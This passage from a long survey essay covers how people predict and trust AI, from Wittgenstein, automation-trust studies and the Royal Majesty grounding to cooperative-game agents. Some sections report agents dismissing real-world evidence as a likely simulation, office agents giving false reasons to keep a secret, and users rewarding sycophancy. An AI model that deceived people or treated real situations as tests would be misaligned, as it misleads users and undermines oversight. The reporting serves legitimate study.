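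Wittgenstein says something similar about rules. A machine can print 2, 4, 6, 8, which fits the rule "add two". On Fenoglio's reading, following the rule also requires taking part in a practice where others can object if the next number is 9. Wittgenstein called the shared background to such practices a form of life. He remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it, because we share too little of its life.

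Fenoglio combines this with the work of Robert Brandom, who argues that asserting something means taking on a commitment. Other people can ask for reasons and hold the speaker to what follows from the claim. If a pharmacist tells Leila that her tablets are safe to take together, the pharmacist has to answer for it. If a chatbot produces the same sentence, Fenoglio argues, only humans can decide whether it is correct, bear responsibility for acting on it, and give it any practical standing. A more capable model does not change this, but it makes people more likely to forget it.

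A chatbot can also tell Leila that she has misread a label, and she may accept the correction. Fenoglio would say that it counts as a correction only because she accepts it. But Leila also has to accept a correction from the pharmacist, so her acceptance can't be the difference between the two. The difference is probably what can happen to the pharmacist for being wrong.

Fenoglio's argument doesn't show that AI is unpredictable. Suppose Leila knew that a chatbot had answered 9,999 of the last 10,000 questions about tablets correctly. The argument would give her no reason to think the next answer was less likely to be correct. The argument matters more for trust, because Hawley and Holton both require a trustee who can have commitments or be responsible for meeting them. Fenoglio emphasises human embodiment and social life, but his test is whether others can challenge and sanction a participant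 who then bears the consequences. He leaves open whether future institutions could put an AI system in that position.

### Doubting that the world is real

A recent incident shows a more practical difference. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, about agents acting on the real internet. The agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away signs that they were dealing with real people. Taraz and colleagues add that the largest real-world incidents of 2026 all involved agents that already had an adversarial task, such as a cybersecurity test.

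If a human security tester broke into a real company's network by mistake during an exercise, she would need a very good reason to think the company was imaginary, because she has lived in one continuous world since birth. The suspicion is less strange for language models, which often train and take tests in artificial environments. An observer who assumed that the agents would weigh the evidence as a person does would have expected more caution. Someone who knew how readily they suspected a simulation would have predicted their behavior better, and could still have done so in terms of beliefs and goals.

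### Predicting models by their beliefs and goals

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) write in *Where is the Mind?* that attributing beliefs and desires to language models is "remarkably useful" for predicting what they do. This approach, known as the intentional stance, doesn't require deciding whether models have minds. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* likewise treats belief and desire as fairly shallow concepts, meaning that whether they apply to a system depends less on its inner workings than it does for some other psychological concepts.

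They do require some stability, however. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether they have stable dispositions to act. A description of someone's goals is of little use for prediction if the goals change whenever somebody rewords the question. Some models' verdicts on moral dilemmas changed in this way.

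An experiment by Taraz and colleagues shows that such descriptions can work well. They simulated an office in which AI agents divided up tasks on behalf of employees. Private messages revealed that two employees wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed them, and other agents kept asking the reason for each choice. An observer who described an agent as trying to respect its employee's wish and keep it secret would have expected it to make excuses. Among agents running on seven openly available models, 135 out of 140 tried to avoid the colleague, and 107 of these gave a false or misleading reason.

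Instructions also changed the agents' behaviour as this description would suggest. About 71% revealed the real reason when their instructions included nothing about confidentiality, but only 1% did when strongly instructed to keep personal information private. The researchers did not ask anyone to predict these results beforehand, so the experiment shows only that the description fits them.

An observer also has to decide what the beliefs and goals belong to. One model can take part in a vast number of conversations at once, playing a patient tutor in one and a villain in another. Beckmann and Butlin cite several philosophers who conclude that no single set of beliefs and desires fits the model as a whole. They think beliefs and desires more plausibly belong to the model within one conversation, or to a persona. So what Leila learns about a chatbot's aims on Monday will help her on Friday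 only if she is still dealing with much the same character.

A psychological description can also fit for the wrong reason. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it received a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident, and fell somewhat when a relaxation exercise followed. The model may have had something like anxiety that then eased, or it may only have produced the answers made likely by the many accounts in its training text of how people feel after accidents and relaxation exercises. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out the second explanation.

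The difference is unimportant for predicting the questionnaire score, but it matters in situations that people have rarely or never written about. A model continuing a familiar story about anxiety will act as an anxious person would while the story still applies, but after that its behaviour may stop resembling a person's. Few human stories describe running as thousands of copies or spending most of one's existence in tests. Beliefs and goals are therefore likely to be a better guide to how a chatbot will discuss Leila's quarrel with her sister than to what an agent will do on an unfamiliar network.

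### What training could change

In *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) suggest a way to find the source of a difference between people and AI. A difference that disappears when the prompt, role or objective changes probably comes from the context, while one that persists probably has a deeper source, such as the network's architecture or the way it represents the world. By this test, the unusual choices in the potion game probably have a deeper source, since neither reasoning nor acting as a human participant removed them.

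A deep source isn't necessarily permanent, because developers can retrain a network. Molinaro and colleagues suggest using interviews in which people explain how they choose goals. Centaur's failure shows that imitating people in other experiments may not be enough, but Gemini's closer match suggests further progress is possible. Training could also reduce strange arithmetic mistakes and teach agents to be careful even when they suspect a situation is only a test.

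Developers can write suitable characters where human writing offers none. The Anthropic researchers propose adding stories about AI systems that are comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory. They cite an experiment in which including more descriptions of well-behaved AI in the pre-training text led to better behaviour after post-training. *Story Imprinting* suggests that such characters will have more influence if they resemble the assistant in manner, though whether they were human or AI made little difference in preliminary tests.

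Training can give a language model more records of other people's childhoods and bodies, but it can't give the model a childhood or a human body in its own past. It also can't make a model's character hard for developers to change. A person's character usually changes slowly, so friends who haven't seen each other for a year can still rely on most of what they knew about each other. After a few thousand new training examples, a chatbot can respond to an insult quite differently than it did last week, even if its name and manner are the same. It is up to the company whether to change its models less often or tell users when it does.

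Training cannot provide accountability either. Developers can train a chatbot to apologise to Leila for a wrong answer about her tablets, but whether anyone has to compensate her depends on the law.

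## How people learn what to expect from machines

Most people know little about how a machine was designed or tested, so they learn what to expect from it mainly by using it. Psychologists and engineers have studied this kind of learning since at least the 1980s, at first in people who supervised automatic equipment in factories, ships and aircraft. They took many of their ideas from research on trust between people.

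### Predictability, dependability and faith

In 1985, the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna described how trust develops between romantic partners. Trust starts with predictability. If a man always rings when he says he will, his new girlfriend begins to expect his calls. She may then decide he is a dependable person and expect him to keep other kinds of promises. Eventually she may have faith that he will look after her in situations they have never faced, such as a serious illness.

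Bonnie Muir suggested that trust in machines develops in the same order as trust between people, from predictability to dependability to faith. But in a 1996 study by Muir and Moray of people running a simulated factory process, faith mattered first, then dependability, then predictability. Jieun Lee (2020) repeated the experiment with 12 students for a dissertation, and dependability was the best predictor of their trust throughout.

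Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, attribute the reversed order to Muir and Moray's participants having read what the automation was for before they saw it work. Lee and See therefore replace the stages with three kinds of information that people can acquire in any order: performance (what a system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A driver might trust her car's cruise control because it has kept a safe distance for a year, because she knows that it measures the gap by radar, or because she has read in the manual that it is meant for motorways. One odd episode will probably disturb her trust less if she knows all three than if she has only the year's record.

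In this research, trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Most philosophical accounts of trust also include what the agent ought to do, which this definition leaves out.

Purpose is the hardest of the three to transfer from people to machines. Between people it concerns motives such as loyalty and goodwill, and Lee and See accept that automation has no motives except those of its designers. Trust between people also goes both ways. In a 2000 experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants quickly lost trust in either one when the pump performed badly. But those who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to hand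 control to the supposed operator, and no more or less likely to hand it to the machine. Bailey's point about other people's opinions therefore also applies to the person who delegates.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Researchers call it misuse when people rely on automation where they shouldn't, and disuse when they reject automation that would have helped. Operators in some paper mills, for example, refused to use automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. People avoid both mistakes when their trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's actual abilities.

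Trust can be right on average but wrong in particular situations. Suppose a system that detects pedestrians is right 95% of the time by day and 55% of the time at night. A driver who always expects it to be right 75% of the time is right on average if she drives equally by day and at night, but she trusts it too little by day and too much at night. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks specificity.

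A well-documented case of misuse occurred in June 1995 on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. According to *Safety Recommendation* (1997) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot didn't detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. An alarm sounded for one second in the chart room behind the main console, but the console's display looked the same as before.

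The ship drifted 17 miles off course. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one and assumed it was the right one, though it probably marked a shoal. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had. When lookouts reported unexpected lights, and then the blue and white water that suggests shallows, the second officer did nothing. The ship ran aground near Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

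If the second officer had switched his radar from the 6-mile range to the 12-mile range, he would have seen Nantucket Island. He had learned to use the navigation system by reading the manuals, watching colleagues and operating it under supervision in routine conditions. The NTSB concluded that he probably had very little experience with malfunctions. On a routine voyage, the display matches the ship's real position, so each voyage would have given him more reason to believe the display and no practice in noticing when it was wrong.

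Trust also reduces the chance of noticing a failure. Muir and Moray found that the more people trusted automation, the less they monitored it. In other experiments that Lee and See describe, people whose only task was to watch an automatic system caught almost all its failures, but those with other tasks missed many, and so did experienced pilots. Giving people ten minutes of manual control partway through substantially improved their detection of later failures. A general inclination to trust machines may not explain these misses. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

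### Trust after an error

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an influential 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray. Participants ran a simulated pasteurising plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 10 practice trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and a pump developed a fault on trials 26 and 40. In this and later experiments, trust rose after successes and fell by much more after failures.

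Trust took time to recover, and Lee and See report that it roughly follows an exponential curve, with the biggest change first. Suppose an operator's trust falls from 8 out of 10 to 4 after a fault, and each good trial then restores a quarter of the remaining loss. Her trust rises to 5, then 5.75, then about 6.3, and is still below 8 many trials later. In another experiment by Lee and Moray, an equation of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

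A faulty pump didn't make operators distrust a separate pump. A small fault with erratic effects reduced their trust more than a large, constant one, because they could learn to allow for the constant error.

Operators were less discriminating in other ways. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. Operators who switched to manual control also stopped seeing how the automatic pump behaved, so they could miss that it had improved. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust may never fully recover.

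People can also abandon a machine that is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast outcomes such as the success of MBA students and chose whether to rely on a statistical algorithm or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the algorithm perform and make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it forecast better than the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

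*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Weight was measured by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, receives advice of 150 and settles on 120 has moved 40% of the way. This finding is compatible with people losing trust in algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make any. Lee and See cite earlier evidence that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find it isn't.

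In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) traced part of the aversion to a belief that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn made people less likely to avoid it. Reich and colleagues call the belief "often faulty", but it is partly right about chatbots. If Leila corrects a chatbot's mistake about her tablets, the chatbot may repeat it in her next conversation, whereas a pharmacist would probably remember the correction.

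### Performance and morality

Factory operators mostly wanted to know whether a pump worked. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of more recent research, concludes that trust in AI also concerns morality, meaning whether a system seems to follow ethical norms and to be sincere. For example, people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they see these weapons as less moral than soldiers, even though better sensors might make them more efficient.

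How much each factor matters depends on the system. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies on five kinds of AI. Performance predicted trust in all five, but it mattered more for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. In a preprint about 20 systems, performance was a stronger indicator of trust than morality for Google Maps, while the reverse was true for killer drones. Studies of age and gender have given inconsistent results.

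Surveys about trust in "AI" in general are hard to interpret. Almost half of the 48,340 people in one global survey said they were willing to trust AI, but trust was higher for its use in healthcare than in managing staff. In a review of over 500 studies in 62 countries, average trust was about 47 out of 100 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia. Everett and colleagues warn that such differences may partly reflect who took part and how people in different cultures use rating scales.

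The meaning of "trust" also varies between languages. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) notes that the Yoruba word used to translate it means dependability, whereas the Tswana word means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. A survey could therefore measure something like reliance in Yoruba and a normative expectation in Tswana. Amugongo and colleagues surveyed 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and who worked with AI or had studied it. Many said that their values came from the communities they grew up in, and they trusted AI less when it used data about people.

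The trust people report may not match how they act. In another preprint, participants from several cultures said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but advice from either changed their judgements by similar amounts. Self-interest also affects trust. According to Everett and colleagues, people trust self-driving cars that protect them as passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians. Passengers in Bailey's example might therefore put the most trust in a car that hits the child.

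That would be a poor reason to call the car trustworthy. Everett and colleagues point out that people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does. Most of the research they review is about what makes people trust AI, and a company could use the findings to win trust without improving its product. But they also report that people see AI as more trustworthy when its performance or its morality improves, so people's judgements depend at least partly on what a system does.

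### Inferring ability from a few answers

An operator who watches a pump for an hour learns something about how it does its one job. A language model can do thousands of jobs, so users have to guess how well it does most of them. In Muir and Moray's experiments, distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component but not to a separate component. A language model has no visible components that users could use to decide how far their distrust should extend.

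Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form expectations of language models. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked whether this changed their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, arithmetic and moral philosophy.

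For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They didn't treat a right answer about a television comedy, for example, as evidence about arithmetic. The changes they did make were regular enough that a small language model Vafa and colleagues trained on the judgements could predict many of them. The model predicted that people would be more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46% of the time, on average) than after a right one (32%), which fits the older finding that failures affect trust more than successes do.

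The way people generalize from a model's answers can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. When she sees the second model solve an advanced problem, she concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of problem. If she has equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

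The user's inference would have been reasonable about a person. People learn single-variable calculus before multivariable calculus, so someone who can do the harder problems can nearly always do the easier ones. Because people share much of their schooling, others can infer a lot about what a person knows from a few answers. A language model doesn't have to learn things in that order. In one of the real examples, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a footballer would be playing after several swaps, then failed a nearly identical question. In another, it answered an economics question correctly but got basic arithmetic wrong.

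Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations would match eight models. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people are confident in a model's right answers and doubt its wrong ones. When both counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. In the version for the highest stakes, where doubting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as expecting a right one, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

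The difference at high stakes is small, and it doesn't mean that people would have received more wrong answers from GPT-4 in total. The score is scaled to each model's own mix of right and wrong answers, so at high stakes it depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions a model gets wrong. This confidence averaged a little over 60% for each of the eight models, so people were overconfident about every model's wrong answers and only slightly more so about GPT-4's.

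All eight models in the study are now obsolete, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's guesses to change as they got to know language models better. They also estimated people's confidence with the small trained model instead of watching people choose which questions to ask. Each judgement followed a single answer, whereas a regular user sees hundreds. She still has to guess about tasks she has never tried, though, and whether her guesses have improved depends on whether newer models' abilities are correlated in ways she can learn.

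### Human manner as a misleading cue

Users also judge a chatbot by its manner. People form impressions of one another's competence and morality from slight cues, often automatically, and irrelevant features such as good looks can mislead them. Everett and colleagues report that people judge AI in much the same way. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

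Even crude software can influence people through its wording. Lee and See describe research from 2001 in which dominant people tended to prefer a program that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". The wording was not evidence of whether the advice was good.

A warm manner can be evidence about a person. If 80% of careful pharmacists explain things patiently, compared with 40% of careless ones, the odds that Leila's pharmacist is careful double when she finds him patient. But a company can give an accurate chatbot and an inaccurate one the same patient manner, in which case Leila learns nothing about their accuracy from it. Manner may still be some evidence with some language models, because training in one trait can bring related traits with it, as happened with insecure code. However, a chatbot learned to give harmful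 advice from the stories about insulted advisers, whose characters stayed friendly.

The same is true of signs of expertise. A colleague who gives you the author, title and year of a scientific paper has probably seen the paper. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) cites a 2024 comparison of chatbots in which between 30% and 90% of references to scientific papers contained errors, and some of the papers did not exist. The figures are old, but they show that a chatbot can produce a detailed reference without the careful work that such a reference usually indicates.

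*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people's trust in an AI adviser depended less on whether it seemed friendly or logical than on whether its style suited the seriousness of the situation. People judge human advisers in a similar way, since a doctor who jokes about a dangerous illness may not have understood it. But a developer can train a chatbot to sound serious about serious matters without improving its advice. Flattery also seems to win trust. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which people rated sycophantic AI as more intelligent and more moral.

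People may also expect a chatbot to behave as a person in the same role would, and what people expect of each other varies widely by role. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025), by Reinecke, Earp and three colleagues, describes four functions that a relationship may serve: care, fair exchange, authority and sex. Americans in an earlier study expected siblings to care for each other without keeping count of favours, and much more hierarchy between a boss and an employee. These expectations predicted other people's moral judgements. For example, refusing a reasonable order seemed worse from an employee, and ignoring someone's emotional needs seemed worse from a friend.

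It is unclear how far this applies to AI. Friends try to meet each other's needs, but Reinecke and Earp assume that current AI systems have no needs. A fair exchange with a chatbot is also hard to define when a company gets the benefit. Reinecke and Earp propose a way to measure what people expect of AI colleagues, teachers and companions, but don't report results. They cite evidence that people may act as though AI systems want things, such as money, while denying that the systems want them.

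If Leila treats a chatbot as a friend, she may expect it to put her interests first, and she may tell it things she wouldn't tell a shop assistant. A human friend has some reason to meet that expectation, because repeating Leila's secrets could end the friendship. The chatbot's behavior depends on its training and the company's policy, and Leila can't learn about either from how the conversation feels.

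### Rare failures, updates and new tasks

Experience best teaches people what to expect from a system when they use it repeatedly for the same task and soon find out whether it succeeded. In this way, the operators of the simulated plants learned which pump to distrust and how to work around a constant fault, although they shared nothing with the pump and often did not know how it worked. So people can learn what to expect from a machine through use alone, though a pump is much simpler than a mind.

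Leila is in a worse position than the operator, who sees the effect on the plant when a pump fails. A wrong answer about tablets may do no noticeable harm, or may do harm that she blames on something else. Carson and colleagues point out that users have to check a chatbot's answers themselves, because its training doesn't preserve the sources. If Leila never checks, she learns only that the answers sounded right.

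Rare failures are difficult to learn about even with perfect feedback. If Leila asks a chatbot 300 questions and confirms that every answer is correct, she can be fairly confident that its failure rate on such questions is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%. A chatbot that gets 1% of them wrong would have about a 5% chance of answering all 300 correctly (0.99³⁰⁰). At two questions a week, asking 300 would take her nearly three years.

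During those three years, the company would probably replace the model, and some of Leila's evidence would then be about the old one. In the factory experiments, operators' trust lagged behind changes in a machine's reliability even though they could watch the machine. Leila might not know that her chatbot had changed. If the new version were worse, she would go on trusting it too much until she caught enough mistakes.

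Trusting a machine with a new task requires something like faith, the final stage of trust in Rempel's model. A woman who has never seen her partner look after her in an illness can still expect him to, because she has known other people and how their kindness in small matters relates to their kindness in large ones. Someone who has asked a chatbot about tablets has much less to go on when deciding whether to let it order them. Even if it has answered every question well, that may not help her predict how it will use her bank card.

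Other people's experience can partly make up for the limits of a user's own. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the profession's training and regulation. Reputation can also mislead, and they cite an experiment in which false gossip made a warning system seem more reliable than it was. But pooled experience can reveal rare failures. If 10,000 users each ask one question a day, a one-in-a-thousand failure will occur about ten times a day, and others can learn from it if those users recognise it and somebody collects their reports.

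After the *Royal Majesty* ran aground, the NTSB recommended formal training rather than simply more time using the system. It also called for comparing positions from independent receivers and for alarms that keep sounding until someone responds. Leila could do something similar on a small scale by asking the chatbot questions her pharmacist has already answered, and asking them again after an update.

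## Acting alongside people: cooperative games and self-driving cars

Two people carrying a sofa downstairs each have to fit every step to what the other is about to do. They can't stop to think, as an operator who doubts an automatic pump can by switching it off. Researchers have studied machines in a similar position in cooperative games and on public roads. Some of these machines learned from records of human behaviour and others didn't, so comparing them can show how much the records help.

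### Two equally good conventions

In one cooperative game, two cooks carry food around a central kitchen counter, through a passage wide enough for only one person. Each can go clockwise or anticlockwise. They serve a soup and earn 1 point if they go the same way, but collide and earn nothing if they go opposite ways.

Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Suppose an untrained agent goes clockwise 51% of the time. When its partner is a copy, going clockwise earns 0.51 points on average and going anticlockwise earns 0.49. Training therefore makes the agent slightly more likely to go clockwise, which raises the average score for going clockwise, and this continues until the agent always goes clockwise. An agent that started at 49% would end up always going anticlockwise.

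Each agent gets a perfect score with copies of itself, but the two would collide every time they worked together. Suppose the cooks in a real restaurant go clockwise 80% of the time. The first agent would score 0.8 with them and the second 0.2. Nothing in either agent's training could have shown which was better, but a few recordings of the cooks would have been enough to show it.

Self-play works much better in chess and Go than in cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains that an opponent's unexpected mistake helps the agent, while a partner's hurts them both. Language is the extreme case of cooperation, since an agent that developed its own way of communicating through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

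Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to solve the problem without human data. Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner the agent has never met. In their example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who pick at random from the nine will match only one time in nine, averaging 0.11 points, so both should choose the tenth. The paper's training method, other-play, leads agents to this choice by randomly relabelling equivalent options during practice, which stops them from relying on an arbitrary one.

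People often have another solution. Two friends who lose each other in New York can each go to a landmark they expect the other to think of. Hu and colleagues point out that such choices depend on shared context, which other-play assumes the partners don't have.

### Training with records of human play

Carroll and colleagues tested how useful records of human play are for training agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and used half the data to train a program that imitated human players. They then trained an agent to work with the imitator. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another with a varied population of artificial partners.

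Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two, where the imitator was a poor model of human play. In some kitchens, a person and this agent outscored two people playing together.

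One kitchen was a ring, like the one in the example. The self-play agents usually expected everyone to go in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot, so an agent might wait beside it while its human partner filled the bottom one.

Human players learned these habits and worked around them, which may be why the self-play agents did less badly with real people than with simulated ones. A human-agent team's score therefore partly measures how well the human has adapted to the agent.

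The imitator also behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so practising with it might have helped by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not the imitator resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the agent trained with varied artificial partners had much the same trouble as the self-play agent, but they couldn't rule it out.

Diplomacy is a harder test because it mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players fight for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player can hardly win without cooperating with others. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. An earlier agent, DORA, trained entirely by self-play, was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in the full game unless it played with copies of itself.

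Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human games. They then trained an agent, Diplodocus, by a form of self-play with a penalty for departing from human play:

value = expected score − λ × distance from human play

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose in some position people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B's expected score is 0.1 higher than A's. With λ at 0.1, the agent would choose B about 23% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it would nearly always choose B.

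Diplodocus models the other players as having a range of λ values but mostly plays with a very low one itself, so it uses the human records more to predict people than to copy them.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The table gives the agents' ranks among the 43 people and agents who played at least five games. Seven equally good players would each have an average score of about 14%.

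| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much less likely to be due to luck. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

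Another agent began by imitating human players, but its moves drifted away from theirs as it trained by self-play without the penalty. Diplodocus-High, by contrast, got much better at the game while still predicting human moves well. Conventions learned from people can evidently fade if later training doesn't reward keeping them. This is a reason to check whether language models also lose such conventions as post-training grows, though these agents were far simpler.

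### Equal scores and unequal trust

In the card game Hanabi, players can see each other's cards but not their own. They work together to build five piles in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points, and can give only a few hints about colour or number. Good players agree on what a hint means beyond its literal content, so a hint about one card may mean "play this now".

A self-play agent called SAD averaged 24.0 points with itself but only 3.0 with agents trained separately by the same method. An agent trained by other-play, which discourages arbitrary conventions, averaged 24.1 with itself and 22.5 with separately trained partners, but only 15.8 in a small early test with people. These figures come from studies with different conditions, but they suggest that avoiding arbitrary conventions helps agents coordinate with similar agents much more than with people.

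In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer. The participants didn't know which agent they were playing with. Their scores with the two agents were not significantly different, but they strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, and thought it understood them better. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reports that participants found the other-play agent unpredictable and unreliable even when the team scored well.

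One participant complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Experienced players rated the agent worse than novices did. More experienced players tended to score higher with SmartBot, but the link between experience and score was weaker with the other-play agent and could have been due to chance. Experienced players may have been unable to use what they knew about how people play when they played with that agent.

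A later study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), describes SmartBot as using common human conventions. Other-play assumes that the partner has trained in the same way, which no person has. It also leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. For example, some other-play agents use a colour hint to mean that they are about to discard their fifth card, a convention that a person would need a long time to work out.

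The two agents differed in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't prove that conventions caused the preference. But if calibrated trust depended only on a partner's results, people should have trusted both agents about equally. Siu and colleagues explain the difference partly by legibility, or how clearly an agent's actions show its intent. Legibility helps in Hanabi because players need to understand a hint to plan around it.

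### Coordinating without human records

Newer methods get better results with people without copying them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, an agent that learned to work with partners that followed many different conventions. In a test with 25 people in Overcooked's ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human. Its training had produced several conventions that people also use, and it could recover when a partner departed from them. This supports the explanation, which Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, that variety in training can make up for much of the missing human data.

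Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create variety differently, by blocking some of the game's possible situations during training. This produces many virtual versions of the game and exposes the agent to partners who play imperfectly in different ways. They report that the resulting agents also work well with people.

Avoiding arbitrary choices isn't always enough. If one cook says "pass me that one" to another and there are three identical bowls on the counter, no general rule identifies the right bowl. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) therefore gives agents a signal based on what both partners are attending to, much as the second cook might look where the first is looking.

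The best recent results come from general-purpose language models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program to play it. Each model could test its program only by pairing it with a copy of itself, but was told to make it work with independently written partners. Earlier research had found that similar programs written by older models, including GPT-5.2, coordinated badly even in simple tasks.

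One kitchen in a newer version of Overcooked requires players to settle on a convention as they play. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 145 points when paired with copies of themselves and −81 with separately trained partners. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 161 with copies of themselves and 155 with programs from other runs of the same model. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

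These programs had no recordings of human players to learn from, but the models that wrote them had learned from a huge amount of human writing. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that this shared knowledge may help the programs work together, and note that people also rely on shared understanding when they cooperate with strangers. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods in them. If shared knowledge is the reason, independently built systems get something like a common culture from human writing.

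AI systems can also get human conventions from text. Without instructions, Claude Fable 5.1's Hanabi programs averaged 14.9 points with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular with human players. After the model received a written description of those conventions, the average rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. Chirra and colleagues tested earlier methods with this bot, and none scored above 5.6.

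The same description didn't help Fable's programs play with other bots, which had learned from records of human games. Their average score with these bots fell from 19.3 to 18.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Knowing one group's conventions doesn't necessarily help with another group. Chirra and colleagues tested their programs only with other programs, and warn against treating the results as evidence of safe coordination with people.

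### Crash records

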